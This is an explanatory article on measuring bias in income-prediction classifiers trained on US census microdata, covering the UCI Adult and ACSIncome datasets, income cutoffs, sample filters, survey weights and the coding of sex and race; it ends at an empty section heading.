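# Bias and fairness in income-prediction models trained on census microdata

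## The census income task and why fairness researchers use it

The census income task is a standard exercise in machine learning. A model uses facts about a working adult, taken from a US Census Bureau survey, to predict whether that person's income is above $50,000 a year. Since 2009, researchers have used the task to study fairness by comparing a model's predictions and mistakes between women and men or between racial groups.

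The records are microdata, which are individual people's survey answers with identifying details removed. Each row describes one person, and the columns, or features, give age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, marital status, sex, race and a few other attributes. A final column, the label, records whether the person's income was above the income cutoff of $50,000. A classifier is a model fitted to some of the rows, the training set, and then used to predict the label for the remaining rows from their features. These predictions don't affect anyone's loan or job. Because the file already contains the correct label for every row, a researcher can check each prediction and count the mistakes for each group.

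### UCI Adult

For most of its history, the task has relied on one dataset, UCI Adult. Barry Becker extracted it from Census Bureau records. He and Ronny Kohavi, a colleague at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of practice datasets. The repository's entry, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 rows and 14 features. Becker kept only people older than 16 who worked at least some hours and had more than $100 of income.

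The entry gives the source as the "1994 Census database", which is ambiguous because the Bureau publishes several data products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the file by reconstructing it from the 1994 income supplement of the Current Population Survey. They searched the supplement's more than 400 candidate variables for those that matched UCI Adult exactly, row by row. Thirteen of the 15 columns (the features plus the label) matched exactly, and native country matched very closely. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and restores the dollar incomes that Becker and Kohavi had reduced to a binary label.

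The column that did not match was "fnlwgt", short for final weight. According to the original codebook (Grinnell College hosts a copy), Census Bureau staff adjust these weights until the sample agrees with independent population estimates by state, age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. A model that uses all fourteen columns as ordinary features therefore treats a sampling adjustment as if it were a characteristic of the person.

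The remaining features are easier to interpret. Those not yet named are the type of employer, the person's relationship to others in the household, capital gains and losses, and native country. Education appears twice, once as a category and once as a number. According to the 1996 notes, copied in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 23.93% of the people have incomes above $50,000. About 7% of the rows lack a value for employer type, occupation or native country, and many researchers drop them, which leaves 45,222 rows. The notes at one point describe the label as "salary", but the codebook shows that Becker and Kohavi based it on gross income, so someone with a modest wage and a large capital gain can be above the $50,000 threshold.

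Researchers first used the file to compare learning algorithms, not to study fairness. Kohavi wanted larger databases for such comparisons, and in *Scaling up the accuracy of Naive-Bayes classifiers* showed that naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, gains less from extra data than decision trees do. Kohavi's hybrid of the two had an error rate of 14.10% on UCI Adult, against 16.12% for plain naive Bayes. The dataset's notes call the task a "hard domain with a nice number of records" and list results for seventeen algorithms, including one that crashed.

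### How the file entered fairness research

The earliest fairness paper on UCI Adult that Ding and colleagues could find is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy. They wanted to find an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given two-valued attribute, such as sex. To test a solution, they needed data that recorded such an attribute, which UCI Adult did. An earlier paper on discrimination in data mining had used German Credit, a much smaller dataset of 1,000 bank customers.

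*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) made the UCI Adult file popular. Its method replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities over a small number of "prototypes", typical points in the same space as the records. Training balances three aims: women and men should be equally likely to map to each prototype, the prototypes should preserve as much of the original record as possible, and they should still predict income well. On UCI Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the largest remaining difference between the groups on any prototype was 0.0027.

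Almost any column of census data can serve as a second label, and Zemel and colleagues then used age as one. They removed age from the records, trained the prototypes on income as before, and used them to predict age. Compared with a direct prediction from the raw features, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the difference between the groups' predictions fell by more than 97%. Later researchers adopted both the method, as a standard baseline, and the test file.

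Using Google Scholar, Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used UCI Adult by 2021. *Algorithmic fairness datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) covered a narrower set of 558 fairness articles from selected conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Of these, 118 used UCI Adult, 81 used COMPAS (records of criminal defendants in Florida) and 35 used German Credit. The proportion using UCI Adult is higher in some specialities. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers models trained across many separate data holders, found it in 33 of 48 works.

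Fabris and colleagues attribute the file's popularity to its appearance in influential early papers, which gave anyone with a new method a reason to test it on the same data as everyone else. They also grant that the file has some merits. It comes from a human process, records protected attributes, and includes groups with different base rates, the shares of people whose true income is above the cutoff. The Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the US population and sent trained, paid interviewers to collect the data, so it was not invented to make an algorithm look good.

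Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task "contrived", since it is hard to see who would need to guess a person's income bracket from census records. Lenders and advertisers do estimate incomes, but from other data and for other purposes. Fabris and colleagues also mention that the data are old and that people tend to under-report income in household surveys.

Heavy reliance on one dataset also creates a risk that a method's success is specific to that dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models to compare seven bias-reduction methods and an untreated baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. No method was consistently best, and the rankings shifted considerably between combinations. A ranking obtained on UCI Adult alone is therefore weak evidence about what will work elsewhere. Simson and colleagues also found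 that fairness studies were still relying on the same three datasets as before.

### Two surveys and a replacement

Neither version of the task uses the census itself, which counts the whole population every ten years. UCI Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government uses to produce its official unemployment figures. Once a year, the Census Bureau adds questions on income. This supplement is the official source of national income and poverty estimates, and in 2026 it covered about 89,000 households, according to *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Interviewers collect it from February to April and ask about the previous calendar year, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage*. A file dated March 1994 therefore contains incomes from 1993.

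The American Community Survey is much larger. The Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million households each year, and federal law requires them to answer, whereas the Current Population Survey is voluntary. The questions cover ancestry, citizenship, education, work, income, disability and housing. The Bureau releases the answers of a subset of respondents as public microdata. To make individuals harder to identify, it gives only coarse locations and caps the highest values of some variables.

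Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome from these microdata to replace UCI Adult. They distribute it in the Python package folktables, along with four related tasks on health coverage, employment, commuting and moving house. ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 cutoff, but users can change it with one setting, and the choice of cutoff substantially affects measured bias. It also keeps nearly the same inclusion criteria, requiring people to be older than 16, work at least one hour a week and have an income of at least $100.

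ACSIncome's ten features are age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship within the household, weekly hours, sex and race. The list is the same as UCI Adult's, except that it omits the survey weight, the duplicate education column, capital gain and capital loss, and replaces native country with place of birth. Some features are more detailed than in UCI Adult. Education has 24 levels instead of 16, and occupation uses the Census Bureau's full list of codes instead of 14 broad groups.

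| | UCI Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Current Population Survey, 1994 | American Community Survey, 2018 |
| Records | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Features | 14 | 10 |
| Accuracy of a constant guess | 76.1% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 85% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of boosted trees | – | 79.7% |

The constant guess in the table is "no" for everybody. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. Accuracy is higher on UCI Adult mostly because a larger share of its people fall below the cutoff, which makes the constant guess right more often. Logistic regression makes a little over a third fewer errors than the constant guess on either file.

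Researchers can also draw ACSIncome separately for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets with the same definition. With UCI Adult, they could not test whether a result holds in another place or year. However, *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper of November 2026 on how people can reverse an unfavourable automated decision, left out the full ACSIncome file and its related tasks because datasets of that size would have required too much computation.

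### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each person, which can be read as the model's estimate of the probability that the person's income is above the cutoff. Someone then chooses a decision threshold, usually 0.5, and the prediction is "above" for every score higher than that. A person with a score of 0.62 is therefore predicted to be a high earner at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.7. The decision threshold is applied to the model's scores and is separate from the income cutoff, which is the dollar amount used to define the label.

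A comparison of prediction and truth has four possible outcomes. "Positive" means above the income cutoff and carries no praise.

- A true positive is a person above the cutoff whom the model places above it.
- A false positive is a person at or below the cutoff whom the model places above it.
- A true negative is a person at or below the cutoff whom the model places there.
- A false negative is a person above the cutoff whom the model places at or below it.

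In a sample of 1,000 people with the same proportions as ACSIncome, 369 have incomes above the cutoff. Always predicting "below" produces 631 true negatives and 369 false negatives. Boosted trees with 79.7% accuracy make about 203 mistakes, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many are false positives, how many are false negatives, or whether the false negatives are mostly women. Lowering the decision threshold can only change predictions from "below" to "above", so it trades false negatives for false positives.

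Which mistake is worse depends on how a prediction is used, and predictions in the census task aren't used to decide anything. Fairness researchers usually treat "above $50,000" as the desirable outcome, as though it were a loan approval. For example, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count a group as discriminated against when the model gives it positive predictions less often than the other group. This convention needs some care when applied to income, because if fewer women than men in the file earn above $50,000, an accurate model will reproduce the difference. Researchers have to decide whether to call this bias in the model when they choose a fairness metric.

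### Testing methods and studying inequality

Social scientists use the same surveys to measure income inequality and look for its causes. Ding and colleagues write that their own contribution "is not in this direction". They offer ACSIncome for testing whether a technique for reducing bias works, how it compares with others, how much it reduces accuracy, and whether it still works in another state. In the documentation, they add that nobody should base substantive investigations of inequality purely on these files.

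The way the data were constructed justifies the warning. The entry conditions exclude everyone without working hours, so the data leave out the effect of unemployment on income. The label sorts incomes into only two classes, so a woman earning $51,000 counts the same as a man earning $400,000. The rows represent the US population only after weighting, which model builders commonly skip. In small states some groups have very few members, and Ding and colleagues caution that conclusions drawn from those few may be highly inaccurate. The files also contain no employer decisions. They record what people earn and a little about who they are, which isn't enough to show whether two people received different pay for the same work.

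The separation is imperfect because the gaps that a method has to deal with come from the society that the survey describes. Ding and colleagues attribute the persistence of unequal error rates in newer and larger data to "persistent social inequality". Known income inequality helps explain why a classifier treats groups differently, but a difference in the classifier's predictions is not reliable evidence of a particular inequality, because it could come from unequal pay, unequal hours, the income cutoff, the coding of the groups or the model itself.

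An audit of an income classifier examines these possibilities in the order the choices arise. The auditor chooses the sample and the income cutoff, decides how to code sex and race, looks for features that act as proxies for them, and picks metrics for comparing the groups. The auditor then measures the gaps, explains them, tries to reduce them, and monitors the model once it is in use.

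## Choosing the sample and the income cutoff

Before there is a model to examine, an auditor decides which people to keep in the data and which income separates the two classes. Researchers who use the census task usually inherit both choices from UCI Adult. Changing either can change the measured gap between groups, even if the learning algorithm and the features stay the same.

### Where $50,000 falls in the income distribution

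In 1994, $50,000 was nearly twice the US median income of $26,000. Ding and colleagues put that cutoff at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that always predicted "below" would therefore be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women, which helps explain why classifiers trained on UCI Adult are more accurate for these two groups than for the whole dataset.

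The cutoff affects the demographic parity gap, here men's selection rate minus women's, as well as accuracy. If a model predicted every label correctly, the share of women it placed above the cutoff (their selection rate) would equal the share who truly are above it (their base rate), and the same would hold for men. The gap would then depend only on the cutoff and the two income distributions. If F<sub>w</sub>(c) is the share of women with incomes at or below a cutoff c, and F<sub>m</sub>(c) is the same share for men, the gap is F<sub>w</sub>(c) − F<sub>m</sub>(c).

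Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018), in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, report that 30% of the men and 11% of the women in UCI Adult are above $50,000, a gap of 19 percentage points. Nearly everyone would be above a cutoff of $200 and hardly anyone above $1 million, so the gap is close to zero at both ends and largest somewhere in between. The ratio of the two rates can be large even where the gap is small. If 1% of men and 0.2% of women are above some very high cutoff, the gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but men are five times as likely to be above it.

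Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of UCI Adult restores the dollar incomes, so they could relabel everyone at cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000 and train a small boosted-tree model at each one. The model's accuracy, demographic parity gap and gap in true positive rates all varied substantially with the cutoff. The true positive rate is the share of people truly above the cutoff whom the model places above it, and the equal opportunity criterion requires it to be the same for each group.

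They then applied three methods for reducing bias at each cutoff. Zemel and colleagues' prototype method changes the data before training, the second method constrains the model during training, and the third, post-processing, adjusts the trained model's decisions. Removing the demographic parity gap reduced accuracy significantly more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who tests a method only at $50,000 will therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost at a cutoff near a middling income.

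The cutoff also affected the trade-off between fairness criteria. When the in-training method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cutoff rose. At high cutoffs, so few people had incomes above the cutoff that wide margins of error on their true positive rates made the methods hard to compare.

Some of this variation may come from tuning. Ding and colleagues searched for the prototype method's settings at the $50,000 cutoff, and they chose their boosted-tree settings because these did slightly better than the defaults at that cutoff. A method tuned at $25,000 might lose less accuracy there. But tuning can't remove the underlying effect, because the base rates change with the cutoff.

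The meaning of $50,000 has also changed since 1994. US consumer prices have more than doubled, so a cutoff with the same purchasing power would now be above $100,000. In the 2018 ACSIncome file, 36.9% of people have incomes above $50,000, which puts the cutoff at about the 63rd percentile. Comparing the 1994 and 2018 files at $50,000 therefore mixes changes in society with a change in the cutoff's position in the income distribution. This problem affects Ding and colleagues' finding that the racial gap in true positive rates is wider in the 2018 data than in the 1994 data.

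The $50,000 cutoff is also further above the median income in some states than in others. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) applied ACSIncome's filters to the 2015 survey and found median incomes of $31,100 in Utah, $36,000 in California and $45,000 in Connecticut. The cutoff is thus 61% above the median in Utah, but only 11% above it in Connecticut.

No income cutoff is neutral. The sample median gives two classes of equal size, and a cutoff taken from a real rule, such as a lender's minimum income, at least corresponds to a decision that someone makes. Repeating the audit at several cutoffs shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used.

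A model can also predict income in dollars, without a cutoff. Fairlearn, a fairness software package, distributes a copy of the data called *ACS Income* that keeps income as a number for this reason. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) used dollar incomes from the 2018 survey and reported means of $70,039 for White Californians and $50,985 for Black Californians, after limiting the top 1% of incomes. With a $50,000 cutoff, an auditor would see only how many people in each group are above it, but not how far above or below it they are.

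### Whose income the label measures

The original notes on UCI Adult, in the University of Toronto copy, include a line of code that selects people for the sample, and one of its conditions is "AGI>100". AGI stands for adjusted gross income. According to IPUMS CPS, a service that distributes Current Population Survey data to researchers, this is a person's income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as contributions to some retirement accounts and alimony paid. Someone with a salary of $52,000 who puts $3,000 into a deductible retirement account has an adjusted gross income of $49,000, which is below the $50,000 cutoff.

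The label also appears to use adjusted gross income, according to the notes on a sister dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), which contains 299,285 records from the 1994 and 1995 surveys. The notes say that the newer label comes from "total person income" and the original one from adjusted gross income, and warn that the two labels may behave differently. Kohavi helped create both files, so the notes are probably well informed.

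The distinction matters because married couples can file one tax return with a single adjusted gross income for both people. The vast majority of American couples have done so since 1948, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *It's Time to End Joint Tax Filing* (2025).

Salimi and colleagues found the problem while testing a program that looks for variables that explain a difference between groups. On UCI Adult, the program identified marital status as the main explanation of the sex gap in income and showed that the file contains more married men than married women. They concluded that the label could be household income for joint filers, and that nobody should use the file to investigate gender discrimination.

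They mistakenly describe the amounts as coming from people's tax forms. According to IPUMS CPS, the Census Bureau calculates them with a tax model, which simulates returns and draws on outside sources such as tax statistics. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because a simulated joint return combines two incomes just as a real one does.

The reconstruction by Ding and colleagues doesn't settle whose income the label measures. They found a survey variable that reproduces the label exactly for every row, and they describe the label as an individual's income, as does the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the file. The exact match identifies the column behind the label, but whose income that column records depends on how the Census Bureau filled it in.

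The most relevant documentation is IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, which describes the survey's adjusted gross income variable for 1992 to 2010: "All persons however value is from tax filing unit head." This can mean two things. If the Bureau copied the couple's amount to both spouses, a working wife would stay in UCI Adult with a label based on their joint income. If the amount appeared only on the record of the head of the filing unit, the condition "AGI>100" would remove the other spouse, usually the wife, and keep the head with a label based on the couple's joint income.

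The make-up of the file supports the second reading. If 30% of men, 11% of women and 23.93% of everyone are above the cutoff, women must be about a third of the records, yet they were close to half of the American workforce in 1994. ACSIncome has almost the same conditions but uses each person's own income, and women are 45% to 49% of its records in the three states that Lucchesi and colleagues examined. Both files require people to have working hours, so that requirement can't explain the difference. A filter that drops wives who file jointly would explain both the shortage of women and the surplus of husbands.

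The documents show that Becker selected people by adjusted gross income, and according to the sister dataset's notes, the label uses it too. The claim that joint filing removed many wives from the file and credited their income to their husbands is an inference, but it fits the numbers well. Comparing husbands' and wives' records in the 1994 supplement would settle it. If the inference is right, part of the 19-point gap comes from how couples file taxes, and the women who remain in the file are disproportionately unmarried.

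ACSIncome avoids this problem. Its label uses the survey variable for a person's total income, and the questionnaire reproduced by IPUMS USA asks for the amounts that "this person received" over the past 12 months. That period ends on the response date, so the 2018 file includes some income from 2017. Total income also includes more than wages, so the label isn't a measure of pay.

### Errors in the recorded incomes

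Both surveys rely on people to report their incomes accurately, and some of the errors differ by sex. The Census Bureau's *Spouses Report Earnings Differently When Wives Earn More* compares answers in the annual income supplement, the survey behind UCI Adult, with tax filings. In the 22.9% of studied couples where the wife earned more, survey answers overstated the husband's earnings by an average of 2.9% and understated the wife's by an average of 1.5%.

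Recorded income also depends on who answers the survey. Both spouses overstate the husband's earnings and understate the wife's, but each misreports the other's earnings more than their own. One member of a household often answers for the others, so some wives' recorded incomes may be their husbands' estimates.

An error of this size changes the label only near the cutoff. If every answer were wrong by exactly the average, a husband in such a couple who earned between about $48,600 and $50,000 would be recorded as earning more than $50,000, and a wife who earned between $50,000 and about $50,760 would be recorded as earning $50,000 or less. Real errors vary around the average, so some people further from the cutoff will also have the wrong label. Overstating husbands' earnings and understating wives' both make the recorded gap between men and women larger than the true one. A model that correctly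 places a mislabelled wife above the cutoff is marked wrong. Tax records also have errors, and can miss self-employment income, for example.

Many people don't report an income. Citro (2024), in *Challenges in Measuring Household Income and Poverty*, describes income as one of the hardest things to learn by asking, and considers current statistics from the supplement flawed by nonresponse. Some households refuse the whole survey, and others skip the income questions. Census Bureau staff fill in missing amounts by imputation, which generally means using the answer of a respondent with similar characteristics.

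Imputation makes a model harder to audit. If the Bureau matches people on age, sex and education, a model that uses the same features is partly learning the Bureau's matching rules, so its accuracy on imputed records is weak evidence of how well it would predict real incomes. Imputation can also make a real difference between groups look smaller when the matching leaves out a characteristic that separates them. In UCI Adult, every label is an estimate because it comes from the tax model.

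Top-coding, the cap on the highest values, is less of a concern here because it cannot move anyone across a $50,000 cutoff. The survey documentation that Ding and colleagues reproduce lists a ceiling of $4,209,995 for total income. It also lists a floor, so losses of $19,998 or more are all recorded as $19,998, which is likewise far from the cutoff. These limits do matter to researchers who predict dollar amounts or compare average incomes, since a few extreme values can dominate an average.

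### Who stays in the sample

Two of ACSIncome's filters, the minimum working hours and the minimum income, exclude people who didn't work or who lost money. Lucchesi and colleagues argued that these people are valid cases for income prediction. They compared four versions of the task on the 2015 data for California, Connecticut and Utah. Two versions kept the standard filters, one with the cutoff at $50,000 and one with it at the sample median. The other two dropped both minimums, one keeping that median as the cutoff and one using the lower median of the enlarged sample.

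| | California | Connecticut | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| People kept by the standard filters | 187,475 | 19,398 | 14,868 |
| People kept without the hours and income conditions | 299,619 | 29,232 | 21,235 |
| Women, standard filters | 46.9% | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Women, without the two conditions | 51.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Median income, standard filters | $36,000 | $45,000 | $31,100 |
| Median income, without the two conditions | $22,500 | $30,200 | $23,500 |

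The two conditions exclude more women than men. In California, dropping them adds about 65,500 women and 46,600 men to the sample, and the share of women above the $36,000 cutoff falls from 43.8% to 29.4%. Two researchers using the same state, year and cutoff could therefore report base rates for women that differ by 14 points if only one of them applied the conditions.

Lucchesi and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on 80% of each sample and tested it on the rest. The choice of version affected the measured gaps between men and women differently in each state. The demographic parity gap differed significantly across the four versions in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. In Utah, the gap in true positive rates at the $50,000 cutoff differed significantly from the gaps in the other three versions. This gap varied much less in Connecticut.

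Sample size may account for part of this pattern. With the standard filters, the test set has about 37,500 people in California but fewer than 4,000 in each of the other states, so a difference that is clear in California could fall within the margin of error elsewhere. The experiment gives no rule for predicting whether a filter will widen or narrow a gap, so an auditor has to measure the effect on the data at hand.

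The right sample depends on the purpose. A lender that considers only applicants with jobs might prefer the standard filters, while a study of who has a high income should include people without work. Adding those people also makes part of the task easier. The preparation script that Lucchesi and colleagues published for California enters missing work hours as zero, and a model can learn that most people with a zero have low incomes. Overall accuracy may then rise even if predictions for workers don't improve.

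### Survey weights

A record's survey weight is the number of people in the population that the record represents. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's notes on the related dataset, analysts must use the weight to draw conclusions about the population but should not give it to a classifier as a feature.

Suppose a sample contains three women with weights of 500, 1,500 and 2,000, and only the first has an income above the cutoff. The unweighted base rate is one in three, but the weighted rate is 500 out of 4,000, or 12.5%. Real samples are much larger and the two rates are usually closer, but an auditor should calculate both. Unweighted rates may be good enough for comparing two algorithms on the same file, but a statement about American women must be based on weighted rates.

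Weights may also have affected who is in UCI Adult. Becker included only records with a weight above 1. Ding and colleagues had no exact match for the weight column, so they left this condition out. They think this is why their reconstruction has 689 more rows than the original.

### Misaligned columns

ACSIncome's ten features don't include the weight or the income in dollars. A researcher who wants either has to get it from the original survey table and match it to the right people, and the matching can go wrong without warning.

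Osei described such a failure in October 2026. To work with dollar incomes, Osei took the income and race columns from the source table, using row numbers from the table that folktables had prepared. But folktables renumbers the rows after filtering. Suppose the first three people in the source table are a child, a retired man and a nurse. If the filters remove the first two, the nurse becomes row 0, and looking up row 0 in the source table returns the child's income. The program runs normally, and the column looks plausible because the incomes are real, but they are matched to the wrong people.

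Osei noticed the error because income had almost no correlation with working hours or education. The solution was to run the package's filtering step on the source table and take the incomes from its output. This restored the expected correlations in California and also worked for Texas. The features, labels and group codes that folktables returns together have matching row numbers, so the problem affects only people who add their own columns.

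The same mistake with the race column could make a biased model look fair. If each prediction is paired with the race of an essentially random person, every racial group will have roughly the same selection and error rates.

### Checklist

- Write down every filter, with the number of people in each group before and after it.
- Give the cutoff as a percentile for each group as well as in dollars, and repeat the main comparisons at the median.
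- Name the income variable, the period it covers, and whether it belongs to a person or a tax-filing unit.
- Where the microdata mark imputed incomes, repeat the analysis without them.
- Remove the survey weight from the features, and use it for any claim about the population.
- After attaching a column, confirm that income rises with hours and education and that each group's base rate matches the source table under the same filters.

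## Coding sex, race and ethnicity

An auditor can compare only the groups that the data distinguish. Coding a protected attribute involves choosing the categories and, if the model uses the attribute as a feature, choosing the numbers that represent them. The auditor's categories don't have to match the model's. For example, an auditor can compare predictions across five racial groups even if the model doesn't use race, or merge the nine race codes that a model uses into two groups.

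### The categories in the two files

UCI Adult and ACSIncome both record sex only as male or female, so researchers cannot use either dataset to test how a model treats nonbinary people or whether it makes more mistakes for transgender people.

Their race categories differ because the federal standard changed between the two surveys. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the standard in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. The last column of the table gives the seven 2024 categories, as listed in Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*.

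| UCI Adult | ACSIncome | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | White; Middle Eastern or North African |
| Black | Black or African American | Black or African American |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Asian; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | Asian; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
| American Indian or Eskimo | American Indian; Alaska Native; a third code for both or unspecified | American Indian or Alaska Native |
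| Other | Some other race; two or more races | – |
| Hispanic origin left out | Hispanic origin left out | Hispanic or Latino |

Interviewers collected the UCI Adult data under the 1977 federal standards for race and ethnicity. These had four racial categories and placed people of mixed background in the one that best matched how their community saw them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Since the 1997 revision, people have been able to report several races. Someone with a Black parent and a White parent might therefore be "Black" in UCI Adult but "two or more races" in ACSIncome, so the Black category covers a slightly different group in each dataset.

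### What merging hides

Both surveys have a separate question on Hispanic origin, but neither file includes the answers. Hispanic people are spread across the race codes, mostly "White" and "some other race".

In California, the coding of Hispanic origin affects about a third of the records. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) combined race and Hispanic origin into five groups for the 2018 data. Its test set was 42.5% White, 33.1% Hispanic, 16.6% Asian, 4.2% Black and 3.6% Other. *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) used race alone for the 2014 data, and 66% of the records were coded as White. Four years of population change can't account for most of that difference, so the larger White group must include many Hispanic people.

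A calculation with Kher and colleagues' group sizes and invented selection rates shows how much coding can change the measured gap between groups, even when the predictions stay the same. In this example, a model places 55% of White and Asian people above the income cutoff, 40% of the Other group, 35% of Black people and 20% of Hispanic people, so the largest demographic parity gap is 35 percentage points. If the auditor merges everyone who isn't White into one group, that group's selection rate is 32% and the gap falls to 23 points. If the auditor instead uses race alone, and two-thirds of the Hispanic people are in the White group and none in the Black group, the White selection rate drops to 43% and the gap between White and Black people shrinks from 20 points to 8.

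Kher and colleagues used both coarse and detailed groups. On UCI Adult they compared White people with everyone else, and boosted trees that didn't use race had a gap of 9.5 points. On the Californian data, the same type of model had a gap of 35.3 points between the two groups furthest apart. The different groupings explain only part of this difference, since the files also differ in place, year and where the cutoff falls in the income distribution. The smaller gap is not evidence that models trained on UCI Adult are fairer.

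Merging race codes has a statistical justification. Mougan and colleagues' Californian data include only 379 people under the "American Indian" code. Half of the data went into training, which left about 190 of them for testing, so a selection rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed codes in the data, merge them only for comparisons that need it, and report the size of every group. An auditor who wants Hispanic origin in ACSIncome has to add it from the source table, taking the same care over row numbers as for dollar incomes.

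### Comparisons across years

In 2020, the Census Bureau added write-in lines under "White" and "Black" to the American Community Survey's race question and changed how it codes the written answers. Someone who ticks "White" and writes "Mexican" now counts as both White and some other race, and so falls under "two or more races". The White group shrank and the multiracial group grew much faster than the population could have changed.

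ACSIncome's standard files end in 2018, so the change affects only researchers who extend the task to later years. If the gap between White and Black people in their results has widened or narrowed since 2018, part of that shift may come from people moving between categories. Putting all Hispanic people in one group, whatever their race, should make the comparison steadier, because the Hispanic-origin question is separate and many of the people who changed category are Hispanic.

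The 2024 standard would cause another break. OMB (2024) replaced the 1997 rules, and the Census Bureau (2024) describes the main changes as a single question on race and ethnicity, a new Middle Eastern and North African category, and more detailed answers. The single question was mainly a response to the growing number of Latinos choosing "some other race", according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Some researchers worry that the single question will make the statistics on Afro-Latinos less clear. Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new form hasn't reported a race under the older definition, so an auditor can't assign that person one of ACSIncome's nine race codes without guessing.

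The standard remains in force, but the American Community Survey has not adopted it. OMB (2025) kept the provisions in effect but extended the deadlines. Agencies now have until September 2029 to change their forms and, under OMB (2026), until March 2027 to submit their plans. In December 2025, the Census Bureau proposed changing the survey's questions in 2027, but it left the change out of a follow-up notice in May 2026 (The Census Project, *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey*, 2026). TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) quotes a supplement in which the Bureau confirmed that it would use the 1997 standards. The main break in the series is therefore still the one in 2020.

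The Current Population Survey may help researchers compare race and ethnicity data collected before and after the change from the 1997 to the 2024 federal standards. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes a trial, due to start in November 2025, of how answers differ under the two standards. Such a trial can show how group sizes and average incomes shift when only the question changes.

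Two other policies could affect future data. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes restricting demographic questions in the decennial census, and race and ethnicity are planned to be dropped in 2030. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, still described this as a proposal in November. The change wouldn't remove race from the American Community Survey, but it would weaken the population totals that statisticians use to check and weight surveys. The Commerce Department has also banned the Bureau from adding random noise to protect respondents' privacy. According to Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), such noise is often the only way to release detailed microdata, so future files could have coarser race codes.

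### Turning a category into numbers

The survey files store race as a code from 1 to 9. The order is arbitrary, but a logistic regression given the raw codes would treat the value for Asian (6) as twice the value for American Indian (3). Researchers therefore usually re-encode the attribute before fitting the model.

One-hot encoding creates a column for each category and puts a 1 in the column for the person's own category and a 0 in the others. Target encoding uses a single column and replaces each category with the share of its members in the training data whose income is above the cutoff. The table adapts an example from Mougan and colleagues to the census task.

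| Race | Above the cutoff? | One-hot: White | One-hot: Black | One-hot: Asian | Target encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| White | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| White | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Asian | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One-hot encoding treats all categories as equally different. It works well for nine race codes but becomes unwieldy for hundreds of occupations. Target encoding stays compact with any number of categories, but it is unreliable for small groups. In the example, the only Black person gets a 1 and the only Asian person a 0, which are their own income labels. A model trained on these rows could learn to predict that every Black person is above the cutoff and every Asian person is below it.

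Smoothing reduces this problem by pulling the rates of small groups towards the overall rate. For a group of n people, the encoded value is

encoded value = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), where w = n / (n + m).

The analyst chooses m, which sets how strong the smoothing is. The effect is the same as adding m imaginary people to each group, whose combined rate equals the overall rate.

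Suppose m = 100, the overall rate is 36.9% (as in ACSIncome), and 75% of a group's members are above the cutoff. In a group of 4 people, w is 4/104, or about 0.04, and the encoded value is 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.96 × 0.369, or about 0.38, which is close to the overall rate. In a group of 4,000, w is 4,000/4,100, or about 0.98, and the encoded value is about 0.74, which is close to the group's own rate.

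Another option is to add random noise to the encoded values during training so that the model can't rely too heavily on any exact value. Both techniques are forms of regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

### Bias that more data would reduce

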